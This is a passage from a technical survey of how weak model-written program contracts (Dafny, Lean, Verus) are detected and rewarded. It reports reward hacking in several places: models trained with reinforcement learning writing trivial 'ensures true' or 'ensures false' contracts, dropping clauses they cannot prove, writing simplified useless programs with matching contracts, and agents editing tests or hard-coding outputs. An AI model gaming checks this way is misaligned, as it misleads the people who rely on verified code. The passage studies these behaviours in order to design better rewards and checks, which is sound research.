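The method covers only deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so they can never produce any of the altered pairs. By default, the researchers ask for five inputs per program and three wrong outputs per input. About 12 wrong pairs per program remain after they remove duplicates and tests that don't run. A perfect score can mean either that the contract is strong or that the tests are easy, so another model then looks for weaknesses that the tests might miss. The researchers spent about $250 to make 58,256 wrong pairs for 5,002 programs.

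Their main example is a method `Max` that returns the largest number in an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. Here are two contracts that the program satisfies:

```
// Contract A
requires a.Length > 0
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> m >= a[i]

// Contract B
ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> m >= a[i]
```

| Input | Program's output | Wrong output | Contract A | Contract B |
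|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 (the sum) | Admits | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Admits | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Admits | Admits |

Contract A scores 1/4. It admits 14 and 100 because both are at least as large as every element, and it admits any output for the empty array because its precondition excludes that input. Contract B has no precondition and requires the result to be in the array, so it scores 3/4. It still admits 99 for the empty array, because its first clause applies only to non-empty arrays and its second is trivially true when there are no elements. Adding `ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1` raises the score to 4/4.

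### Why `ensures true` is tempting

The reward adds up four parts, each of which counts only if the previous steps succeeded:

- 0.05 if the answer contains Dafny code in a usable form;
- 0.15 if the code compiles;
- 0.30 if it verifies;
- 0.50 × (wrong pairs rejected / all wrong pairs).

Contract A earns 0.625, Contract B earns 0.875, and the complete contract earns 1.

The fourth part makes a complete contract the best answer, but `ensures true` can still be a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the model's behaviour make the reward worse even though a better answer exists. The reason is that a more ambitious contract is harder to prove. Suppose a serious attempt always compiles, verifies with probability p, and rejects a share s of the wrong pairs. Its expected reward is

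0.20 + p(0.30 + 0.50s)

`ensures true` reliably earns 0.50, if the reward has no special rule against it. The serious attempt does better only if

p > 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50s)

A contract that rejects every wrong pair gets a higher average reward than `ensures true` only if p, the probability that the attempt verifies, exceeds 37.5%. For a contract that rejects half of the wrong pairs, p must exceed about 55%. Before this training, the largest model verified about 5% of its attempts on the harder evaluation set. At that rate, a perfect contract gets an average reward of 0.24, less than half the reward for `ensures true`.

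Huang and colleagues therefore give a reward of 0 to trivial specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. Without this rule, a trivial specification would receive 0.50, more than the 0.20 given to a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify. In a group of seven such attempts and one `ensures true`, group-relative training now favours the attempts instead of the trivial specification. The rule works only if the check detects that a specification is trivial. A check that looked only for the standard forms would miss a disguised tautology such as `r != 0 || r != 1`, which would still receive 0.50.

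### What the training achieved

The researchers trained four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on translated Python programs, then tested them on 232 longer programs from programming contests. The table shows the largest model's results with eight attempts per program. The second row shows results for a reward in the style of Re:Form, the earlier study of training on Dafny, which rewards a contract only if Dafny can prove that it implies a reference contract.

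| Model | Programs verified | Wrong pairs rejected | Contract implies the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.21% | 21.35% | 6.47% |
| Trained against a reference contract | 14.22% | 19.98% | 7.76% |
| Trained on wrong pairs | 16.81% | 27.00% | 9.05% |

The abstract reports relative improvements of 49.96% in verification and 26.46% in the rejection of wrong pairs. In absolute terms, both rates rose by about 5.6 percentage points, which for verification means 13 more programs out of 232. Rejection of wrong pairs improved at all four model sizes, so chance is a less likely explanation. The trained model also rejected slightly more wrong pairs than GPT-5.1, which rejected 26.33%, but GPT-5.1 verified more programs (22.84%).

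The first two columns must describe different sets of contracts. If a contract that failed to verify counted as rejecting nothing, the average rejection rate could not exceed 16.81%, the share of programs that verified. The 27.00% average must therefore either include contracts that failed to verify or leave out the programs whose contracts failed. Either way, at most 16.81% of programs received a contract that was both proved and strong.

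Rewarding stronger specifications also raised the share of programs that verified. Huang and colleagues attribute this to calls between methods. The test programs have 5.7 methods on average, and if one method's contract is too weak, the methods that call it can be impossible to verify.

The researchers also removed parts of the reward in turn, using the model with 1.5 billion parameters:

- Without the wrong pairs, rejection fell from 22.24% to 19.11% on a single attempt, and fewer programs verified.
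- Without the reward for verification, rejection rose to 29.42%, but the share that verified fell below 1.72%, its level before reinforcement learning.

In the second case, the model could gain by writing a postcondition that is too strong. The most extreme example is `ensures false`, which rejects every input-output pair, right or wrong. Tests with wrong outputs are therefore useful only alongside a check that the contract accepts correct ones.

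A smaller example shows why a reference contract can be a poor target. The method `findItem` reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract required only that a matching item exist when the answer is "found", so a program that always answers "not found" satisfies it. This contract rejected two of eight wrong pairs. The model trained against the reference added a clause about only the first item, and its contract rejected five. That contract already implied the reference, so strengthening it further would not have increased the reward. The model trained on wrong pairs wrote "found exactly when a matching item exists", which rejected all eight.

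### Testing specifications written from a description

In SpecRL, a model describes existing code, whereas in VERINA, Ye and colleagues give a model an English description of a task and ask for a Lean contract. Each task has a hand-checked reference contract and a set of tests, with a median of 5 tests that have correct outputs and 12 that have wrong ones. They made at least three wrong tests from each correct one, except where the output is a Boolean, which has only one wrong value.

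Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and Q̂ the model's postcondition. Q̂ is strong enough if

∀x, y. P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y)

The implication would be hard to prove in general, so the evaluator checks it on the tests. For a wrong output to a valid input, P is true and Q is false, so the implication holds only if the model's postcondition Q̂ is also false, meaning that it rejects the output. Lean first tries to settle this by calculation. If that fails, a tool searches random values for a counterexample, and if the tool can't handle the clause, the evaluator returns "unknown".

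OpenAI's o4-mini did best among nine models from 2024 and 2025, with 51.0% of its contracts neither too weak nor too strong as far as the tests could tell. Its attempts break down as follows:

| What the test looks for | Did not compile | Passed | Failed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes a valid input (too weak) | 5.4% | 91.0% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Precondition allows an invalid input (too strong) | 5.4% | 82.1% | 10.7% | 1.8% |
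| Postcondition admits a wrong output (too weak) | 22.7% | 58.5% | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| Postcondition rejects a right output (too strong) | 22.7% | 55.6% | 2.7% | 19.0% |

The tests caught a weak postcondition in only 3.1% of attempts overall, with rates from 0.6% to 4.6% across the nine models. But if every "unknown" were also weak, o4-mini's rate would be 18.8%. Many of the other attempts failed because the model couldn't write valid Lean, so they don't show whether it understood the task.

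The most common error the tests caught was a precondition that allowed too many inputs. One task takes two lists without repeats, the first a subset of the second, but o4-mini's precondition was just `True`, so the contract also covers the invalid pair [1, 1] and [1, 2]. This makes the contract too strong, which doesn't help useless code pass but may make a good program impossible to verify.

The opposite mistake occurred in a task that asks for the k most frequent elements of a list. The description allows k to equal the number of distinct elements, but o4-mini's precondition required k to be smaller, so the program may return anything for the list [5] and k = 1.

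Postconditions often omit a less prominent requirement. In a task that adds two numbers written as lists of digits in reverse order, the model's contract required the right sum and valid digits but did not forbid leading zeros. It therefore accepts [2, 1, 0], which stands for 012, as well as [2, 1]. In another task, the program should return the smallest single-digit prime factor of n, or 0 if there is none. The description makes 0 the right answer for n = 0, but the model's contract requires 2 because 2 divides 0. The contract is both too strong and too weak, since it rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one.

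### Wrong outputs from real programs

In Verus-SpecGym, Agarwal and colleagues collect realistic wrong outputs from Codeforces, a programming contest website. After a solution has passed every official test, other participants can submit an input, called a hack, that is meant to make it fail. If the program gives a wrong answer, the input and wrong output are added to the benchmark. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the input is used to test the precondition.

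The 581 tasks average 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 incorrect outputs each. The model works as an agent that can run Verus and revise its contract, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes. It gets three sample tests, all of which the contract should accept. A contract counts as correct only if it passes every test, including the hidden ones.

| Model | Passed every test | Passed every test it should accept | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
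|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% | 37.8% | 34.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% | 29.7% | 28.8% |

The last two columns are averages over tests, and a contract that doesn't compile fails in both. The gap between them is therefore a rough sign of weak postconditions. GPT-5.3-Codex has by far the largest gap, at 11 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro has almost none. The three models at the bottom lost many points to files that didn't compile, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they understood the tasks.

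The difference between the first two columns shows how much a test set would miss if it contained only correct examples. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the pass rate would have been 76.6% instead of 57.8%. Some of that 18.8-point difference comes from preconditions that allow invalid inputs, not from weak contracts.

One of the tasks gives a list of sticks and asks for four that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. Some model-written postconditions accepted rectangles that did not minimize this value. With sticks of length 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1 and 5, sides of 1 and 2 give the minimum, 6²/2 = 18, while sides of 2 and 8 give 20²/16 = 25. A contract that requires only a rectangle made from the available sticks accepts both. The missing clause has to compare the answer with every other possible rectangle, which is harder to write than a clause about the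 answer alone. Another weak contract accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor, although the task required pairs without one.

Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty contract and each input had a single right answer. The same model solved 153 of them (81.8%) in Python, so it more often had trouble stating the requirement formally than solving the problem.

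These four sources use "sound" and "complete" in different ways. The table translates them.

| What a good contract does | If it fails, the contract is | Lahiri | Huang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows valid inputs | Too weak | Not tested | Complete | Sound | Complete |
| Excludes invalid inputs | Too strong | Not tested | Not tested | Complete | Sound |
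| Accepts right outputs | Too strong | Correct, or sound | Sound | Complete | Complete |
| Rejects wrong outputs | Too weak | Complete | Complete | Sound | Sound |

The last two columns match on postconditions but differ on preconditions. Ye and colleagues ask which programs the whole contract would accept, while Agarwal and colleagues treat the precondition as a separate statement about inputs.

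### Clauses that a computer can't evaluate

A contract may contain a clause that is clear to a logician but that a computer can't evaluate by running it. For the longest increasing subsequence of a list, o4-mini wrote that no increasing subsequence of the input is longer than the result. The clause begins "for all lists s", and there are infinitely many lists. A person can see that only the subsequences of the input matter, but Lean's testing tool can't enumerate all lists, so the test result is "unknown".

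Some contracts can't be run on tests, for example because they use ghost functions or unlimited ranges. Huang and colleagues drop programs with such contracts, which removed 17.0% of otherwise usable programs from the training source and 7.1% from one evaluation source. Agarwal and colleagues instead extended the Verus feature that turns specifications into Rust code to handle sets, maps and ranges over several variables. Their evaluator first asks Verus to prove that the contract accepts or rejects a test's input-output pair, and runs the Rust version only if neither proof succeeds. For at least 86% of the problems, some model wrote a contract that this system could run and that passed every test. However, a faithful contract that uses unsupported features would count as a failure.

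Using the verifier alone avoids running anything, but it can be slow and can fail because of the verifier's own limits. On ten sample programs, Huang and colleagues found it about eight times slower than running the contract. Lahiri points out that concrete numbers can be harder for a verifier than general statements. To confirm that 97 is prime, it has to rule out every possible divisor up to 96. To evaluate a recursive function on a concrete array, it has to unfold the definition about once per element.

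### The score depends on the wrong outputs

A contract's score depends on the test set. For example, the postcondition y ≥ 0 for absolute value can be tested on wrong outputs made by shifting the right output up or down by a random whole number from 1 to 10. For the input −3, the right output is 3, so the contract rejects a wrong output only if the shift is down by 4 or more. This happens 35% of the time, so the contract scores 0.35 on average. For the input −20, every wrong output lies between 10 and 30, so the contract scores 0. Scores from different test sets are therefore not comparable, and a threshold such as Lahiri's 0.66 may not carry over to another set.

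The number of wrong outputs matters too. If a weak contract admits a fraction w of the wrong outputs that a method generates, and the n tests are independent, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

Twelve tests, the average in SpecRL, have a 93% chance of catching a contract that admits one wrong output in five, but only a 46% chance of catching one that admits one in twenty. With 55 tests, the chance of catching the second contract rises to 94%. These figures assume that the tests are independent, which real tests seldom are. When Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of smaller test sets, extra tests helped a lot at first and then less and less, because later tests mostly exposed the same failures as earlier ones.

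The kind of wrong output tested can matter more than how many are tested. The earlier sorting contract that doesn't count repeats still rejects outputs that are out of order, are too short or contain a new value, so most random changes to the right answer would miss the flaw. Only an output like [1, 1, 2] for the input [2, 1, 2] exposes it. Hacks are useful because a nearly correct program is more likely than a random change to produce that kind of output. Agarwal and colleagues found that hacks exposed contract faults that the official tests missed. But hacks exist only for contest problems, so anyone testing a contract for a payment system has to find wrong outputs some other way.

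### Problems with several right answers

The first test in the array task has two correct outputs, [4, 5] and [5, 4], because both contain the same shared elements. A test that counts every output except the expected one as wrong would penalise a good contract for allowing [5, 4]. Lahiri considered a related check, that the contract allows only the expected output, but rejected it partly for this reason. Lahiri's random changes mostly avoid the problem because, for arrays, they add or remove an element, which changes the length.

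SpecRL is more at risk of penalizing a correct contract that permits several answers. For example, if a search program always returns the first match, a contract that permits any match may lose reward for admitting the others. Training pushes the model towards a contract that describes what the program happens to do, and later improvements to the program may break that contract. Restricting the method to deterministic programs doesn't help, because a task can have many right answers even if the program always returns the same one.

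Agarwal and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using each problem's Codeforces checker. If a hacked program gives an unusual answer that the checker accepts, the benchmark adds it to the outputs that a contract must allow. The method works only for problems that already have such a checker.

### When the program is wrong

Tests made by running a program can be wrong if the program has a bug. Suppose a buggy `Max` returns the smallest element. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], it returns 1, so SpecRL records 1 as the correct output and may list 5 among the wrong ones. A contract that correctly describes the maximum then fails to verify and earns at most 0.20. A contract that describes the minimum can verify and reject every pair labeled wrong, so it can earn the full reward.

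The same assumption affects the correct version of `Max`, which returns −1 for an empty array. The score therefore counts a contract whose precondition excludes empty arrays as too weak. If the author never meant anyone to call `Max` on an empty array, the −1 is incidental and the precondition is appropriate.

Tests can reveal errors in the program only if the expected outputs come from a source other than the program, such as hand-checked tests or a contest's official answers. Those outputs can also be wrong. In three of Lahiri's tasks, a contract labeled "strong" rejected the supposedly right output because the test was wrong. In one of them, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

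## Can proof, adversarial search or a model acting as judge show that a specification is too weak?

Testing can expose a weak contract only through wrong outputs that a person or program has already produced. A proof can cover every output. A language model can also look for useless programs that satisfy the contract, or compare the contract with the English description. The weaknesses each method can find depend on what it compares the contract with.

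### Proving that only one output is possible

If a task has one right answer for every input, a complete contract should allow only one output for every input. An engineer can ask a verifier to prove this:

∀x, y₁, y₂. Pre(x) ∧ Post(x, y₁) ∧ Post(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

For absolute value with the postcondition y ≥ 0, the proof fails because 3 and 5 are both acceptable outputs for the input −3. It succeeds when the postcondition specifies the exact output for negative and non-negative inputs.

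Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAgent*, built this check into a system of language-model agents that writes contracts for C programs. A small test function calls the target function f twice with the same arguments:

m := f(x); n := f(x); assert m = n

The verifier can use only f's contract, so it has to derive m = n from the postcondition. If it can't, an agent uses the failed proof and any counterexample to decide whether a clause is missing. On 50 C programs, the system's contracts covered 88.95% of the reference specifications, compared with 74.47% for SpecGen, an earlier tool that used the same language model. But the system also plans its work, retrieves examples and repairs failed proofs, so these figures don't show how much the uniqueness check contributed.

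The check covers only return values. To catch the harmful changes that a method like `Deposit` makes to an array, it would have to compare the two final arrays. A failed proof can also mean that the verifier ran out of time, so only a counterexample confirms that the specification is too weak.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* uses random testing for the same purpose, because proofs of this kind were expensive in Lean even for simple cases. In its example, a program must decide whether an array is a sorted list that someone has rotated. The model wrote this postcondition:

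result = true → the array is sorted and rotated

For the array [1, 2, 3] the right answer is `true`, but the tool found that `false` also satisfies the postcondition. A program that always returns `false` would therefore pass. Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" fixes the postcondition.

The tool samples random outputs and small variations on the expected one, so a specification may be too weak even if it passes. But the tool found 13 faulty reference contracts in Ye and colleagues' benchmark in nine minutes on one laptop. Comparing generated contracts with those references by proof took about eight hours and brought the total to 16.

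### When uniqueness gives the wrong answer

The formula holds vacuously if no input satisfies the precondition, so the contradictory version of `Discount` passes. The version that requires `percent == 0` also passes, because the formula covers only inputs that the precondition permits. So does a contract that no output can meet, since "at most one output" includes none. To rule out that last case, the engineer has to prove separately that every permitted input has an acceptable output. That proof is also vacuous under a contradictory precondition, so the engineer still needs to give examples of ordinary inputs that the precondition permits.

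Tests can also pass vacuously, because a check of the form "if the precondition holds, so does the postcondition" passes on any input that the precondition rejects. *Spec-Harness* (2026), a method for scoring model-written contracts, therefore counts a wrong output as rejected only if the verifier proves that the precondition allows the input and that the postcondition excludes the output.

A postcondition can also permit only one output and still be wrong. For absolute value, the postcondition `y == 7` passes a uniqueness check, and a program that always returns 7 satisfies it.

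The check can also fault a good contract, such as one that allows both [4, 5] and [5, 4] for the elements that two arrays share. Lahiri objected that such a check is all or nothing and would give this strong contract a score of 0.

A preference for unique outputs can also lead a model to write contracts that are too strong. Because of this preference, two of the 188 contracts generated in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* imposed a restriction that the task didn't, such as a rule for breaking ties.

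One repair is to replace equality with a looser relation. For the shared elements, the engineer can ask for

multiset(y₁) = multiset(y₂)

A contract that leaves the order unspecified now passes, and one that allows missing elements still fails. But someone has to read the task to choose the relation, so the check is no longer fully automatic.

### Comparing a contract with a reference

A trusted reference contract makes it possible to say which of two contracts is weaker. *Re:Form* rewards a model's contract if Dafny can prove two implications:

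Pre_ref(x) ⇒ Pre_new(x)

Pre_ref(x) ⇒ (Post_new(x, y) ⇒ Post_ref(x, y))

Together, the two implications guarantee that any program that meets the new contract also meets the reference. If the reference allows an input, then by the first implication the new precondition also holds, so the program's output satisfies the new postcondition. By the second implication, the output also satisfies the reference postcondition.

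Suppose the reference is the full contract for absolute value. A model's contract with `requires x >= 0` fails the first implication at x = −1. A contract with only `ensures y >= 0` fails the second at x = −3 and y = 5.

When the researchers rewarded the model only for valid syntax and successful verification, the share of contracts that verified rose, while the share at least as strong as the reference contract kept falling. The model dropped clauses it couldn't prove and wrote trivial contracts. Adding the comparison with the reference contract to the reward reduced the verification rate slightly but stopped the fall in quality.

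The comparison works only if the verifier also checks the code, because `ensures false` implies any reference postcondition. Faults in the reference also weaken the comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training references, and a model can match a weak reference with an equally weak contract. If a reference had a contradictory precondition, both implications would hold for any contract.

CLEVER's test is stricter, since it requires a proof of equivalence, but half of its references had arguable errors in Sosso and colleagues' audit. A failed comparison may therefore be the reference's fault. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* gives a useful breakdown for Ye and colleagues' benchmark. An AI prover showed that 150 of 188 generated contracts were equivalent to their references. The researchers inspected the other 38 by hand:

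| Reason for the mismatch | Contracts |
|---|---|
| The reference was at fault | 16 |
| The preconditions differed harmlessly | 14 |
| The description was ambiguous | 3 |
| The generated contract was stricter than the task | 2 |
| The generated contract was wrong | 3 |

Only 5 of the 38 mismatches indicated a fault in the generated contract, so a benchmark that counted every mismatch as an error would have overstated the model's error rate more than sevenfold.

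### Comparing a contract with the code

When no reference exists, the program itself can take its place. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, score a Dafny program and its contract by whether they are equivalent. Ordinary verification shows that the code meets the contract. A second proof is meant to show that the contract allows nothing else. Their example, slightly adapted, is a correct `Max` with a weak postcondition:

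```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}

method CheckMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var m: int := *;
  assume m >= a;
  var value := Max(a, b);
  assert value == m;
}
```

The symbol `*` stands for an arbitrary value. `CheckMax` takes any number that the contract allows and asserts that it equals the result of `Max`. The assertion fails, because for a = 1 and b = 5 the contract also allows 1 and 100.

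This is the uniqueness check in another form. Dafny hides the body of `Max` from its callers, so it can use only the postcondition to reason about `value`, and it has the same information about `m`. Like the uniqueness check, this check therefore rejects contracts that deliberately allow several answers, and neither proof excludes a contradictory precondition. Zeng and colleagues describe their score as free of false positives, which is too strong a claim for contracts that allow several answers.

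The check can also raise false alarms. One of their examples of a weak contract is for a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array. They repaired it by adding a clause that the array's length stays the same, but a Dafny array can't change its length, so the clause excludes no program. The original contract was probably fine, and the failure probably came from how the check represents the array.

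This matters for the figures Zeng and colleagues report on earlier benchmarks. The share of programs that passed was 76.22% in DafnySynthesis, 61.29% in CloverBench and 43.09% in DafnyBench. Not all of the rest had weak contracts, since some contracts deliberately leave behaviour open and some proofs failed. A closer inspection of 50 expert-written DafnySynthesis programs gives better evidence. Fourteen failed. Two of these failed ordinary verification, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to missing postconditions. They could fully repair only eight.

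### When code and contract are both wrong

A program and its contract can be equivalent and still miss the task, especially if one model wrote both. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a chess tournament in which the program should count the ways to arrange the players in a bracket. The model's program and contract both use the formula

count = 2ⁿ⁻¹

where n is the number of players. That is the number of possible results in a fixed bracket, since each of the n − 1 games has two outcomes. For four players it gives 8. The right answer is 24 if every assignment of players to positions counts, or 3 if swapping the two sides of a match makes no difference. The contract is as tight as a contract can be, and the program also passed 85% of the unit tests that a model had generated along with the task.

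GPT-5 had the highest equivalence rate on Zeng and colleagues' new synthetic problems, at 2.65% with four attempts per problem. Many of its equivalent solutions were simplified programs that didn't do what the task asked. Rewarding equivalence therefore still leaves an incentive to write useless code, because a model can earn the reward with an easy program and an exact description of it.

Clover, an earlier system for generating verified code, addresses this by bringing in the English description. Zeng and colleagues adapt its protocol in two steps:

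1. One model translates the contract back into English, and another model judges whether the result matches the original description.
2. A model writes Python code from the contract alone, and the researchers run that code on the task's existing tests.

In the chess example, the translation described a count of possible outcomes, which a reader can easily distinguish from a count of arrangements. The tests in the second step help if they come from a source other than the model, as the official LeetCode tests do. If the same model writes the description, the contract and the tests, one misreading can affect all three.

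Each link to the description depends on a model's judgment. Zeng and colleagues criticise Clover's model judgments for high error rates, but give no figure. Claude-4-sonnet judged that their own translator, Grok-4, succeeded in 82.98% of cases. This percentage measures agreement between two models, so the share of correct translations could be higher or lower.

### Searching for a useless program that passes

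In an adversarial search, a model or another tool tries to write a degenerate implementation that the verifier accepts, as Aggarwal and colleagues' exploit model did. If it succeeds on a non-trivial task, this proves that the contract is too weak, but if it fails, the attacker may just be bad at writing proofs. A contract can also have a weakness that only a long and difficult program could exploit, and a stronger model might still write that program during training.

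For a small class of programs, the engineer can settle the question by proof. To show that no constant satisfies a contract, it is enough to prove

∀c. ∃x. Pre(x) ∧ ¬Post(x, c)

The input x = |c| + 1 shows that no constant output c satisfies the full absolute-value contract, because the only acceptable output is |c| + 1, which never equals c. With the postcondition y ≥ 0, the proof is impossible because c = 0 always works. The proof rules out only constants, so the sorting contract that accepts the list 0, 1, 2 and so on would need a separate argument.

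Zeng and colleagues' translation step includes an informal version of the search. They prompt the model to think of the smallest program that meets the contract and then describe the problem it solves. For a task about checking a visitor's path through a museum, the contract required only that the result be one of four status messages, and Grok-4 described a function that approves every path. This method uses no verifier, so it takes little compute, but nothing confirms that the imagined program would pass verification.

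An engineer can also tighten the contract without changing the program. Suppose a correct program verifies against "if the result is true, the array is sorted and rotated". The engineer strengthens this to "the result is true if and only if the array is sorted and rotated" and runs the verifier again. The program still passes, so the original contract was looser than it needed to be. Vacuity checks in model checking use the same logic, but they only replace parts of a formula with something harder to satisfy, while this method can use any stricter contract.

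This method needs a correct program. If the program always returns `false`, it fails the stricter contract, so the weak one seems adequate. The result also depends on which changes the tool tries. Swapping operators in the first sorting contract, for example, would never add the missing multiset clause. And a stricter contract that passes may only describe an accidental choice the program makes, such as returning the first match when any match would do.

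### How reliable is a model as judge?

A model acting as judge can read the description and the contract and say whether they match. Because it uses the description directly, unlike the uniqueness check, the two comparisons and the adversarial search, it could notice a requirement that both the code and the contract leave out. Some of the filters described earlier, including Tan's and Yang and colleagues', rely on such a judge. The difficulty is finding out how often it is right.

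In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, seven of the 188 contracts turned out to be wrong after the model judge had passed them, and random testing caught two of the seven. Three of the remaining contracts were plainly incorrect. They were too strong in some edge cases, and the generated tests happened to satisfy the extra restrictions. The rate of wrong contracts that the judge passed, 3.7%, is low, but the tasks are short and well described.

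*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) provides the best measurement, though for a related problem: coding tasks whose tests contradict the description. Other research had found that agents given such tasks often edit the tests or hard-code the expected outputs. Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted a test in each of 349 tasks based on real software issues, so they knew which tasks contained a conflict.

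SpecGuard works in three steps, each carried out by a language model:

1. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean.
3. A third connects the two, and Lean checks whether any implementation f could satisfy both.

A conflict certificate is a proof of

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

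In one task, the description requires four-digit years, such as 0001 for year 1, but the corrupted test requires 001. The specification computes 0001, and Lean proves the conflict by comparing the two values. The first agent can't see the tests because it might otherwise copy the corrupted requirement into the specification.

The table compares SpecGuard with a judge that takes a majority vote over five answers. Both use GPT-5.6 Sol.

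| Result | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Said there was no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an uncorrupted task | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Average cost per task | $0.26 | $0.84 |

The judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that the judge also missed nearly five times as many conflicts. This is because it never left a case undecided, although it had the option, while SpecGuard's undecided cases did not count as misses. If those cases were treated as warnings, SpecGuard would catch about 92% of the conflicts but also flag about 24% of the uncorrupted tasks.

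These results don't measure how well either method detects weak contracts. SpecGuard looks for requirements that no program can meet, whereas a weak contract accepts programs it should reject. Weakness also tends to hide conflicts, because a vaguer specification contradicts fewer tests. The judge's 39.8% miss rate is still concerning, because the tasks it measures contained a definite contradiction, and a missing clause may be harder to spot.

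The certificates also need checking. Someone with experience in Lean audited 60 of them and found 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one spurious certificate, the test required an error that the task description did not. The specification had no way to represent an error, so the connecting code returned `false` without reading the test's expected result. The task did contain a real conflict, but the proof was vacuous and would have succeeded for any test. In a separate audit of 99 wrong verdicts, 69% of the errors arose in the step that connects the specification to the tests, and none came from Lean's proof checking.

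There is little evidence on how well a model judge detects weak contracts. In one case, Zeng and colleagues removed the clauses about connections between rooms from a strong contract for the museum task. The translation then stated that the function doesn't check connections, and the judge gave the match 30 points out of 100, a reasonable score for a contract that omits half the task. None of the figures above gives the share of weak contracts that a model judge accepts. Someone could measure it by deleting one clause at a time from a set of good contracts and counting how often the judge notices.

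### What each method needs and costs

| Method | What it needs | What a positive finding shows | What it can miss | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The contract, and expected outputs if done by testing | Two outputs are acceptable for one input | Inputs that the precondition excludes, and a single wrong answer | Nine minutes of testing for 189 tasks |
| Comparison with a reference | A trusted contract | The two contracts differ | Faults that the reference shares | About eight hours of proof for the same benchmark |
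| Comparison with the code | A program with one intended answer per input | The contract allows more than the program does | Mistakes common to both | An extra proof for each program |
| Adversarial search | A strong attacker and a verifier | A useless program passes | Anything the attacker can't find | 32 attempts per contract in Aggarwal and colleagues' system |
| Model as judge | A description | There is a reason to look more closely | Unknown for weak contracts | $0.84 per task for five votes |

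The costs come from different tasks and can't be ranked directly. The judge's figure, for instance, includes exploring a whole code repository, and a judge that only read a short description and a ten-line contract would be much cheaper. The table also mostly leaves out the work of writing a reference. *Re:Form* cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to annotate 50 entry-level programs.
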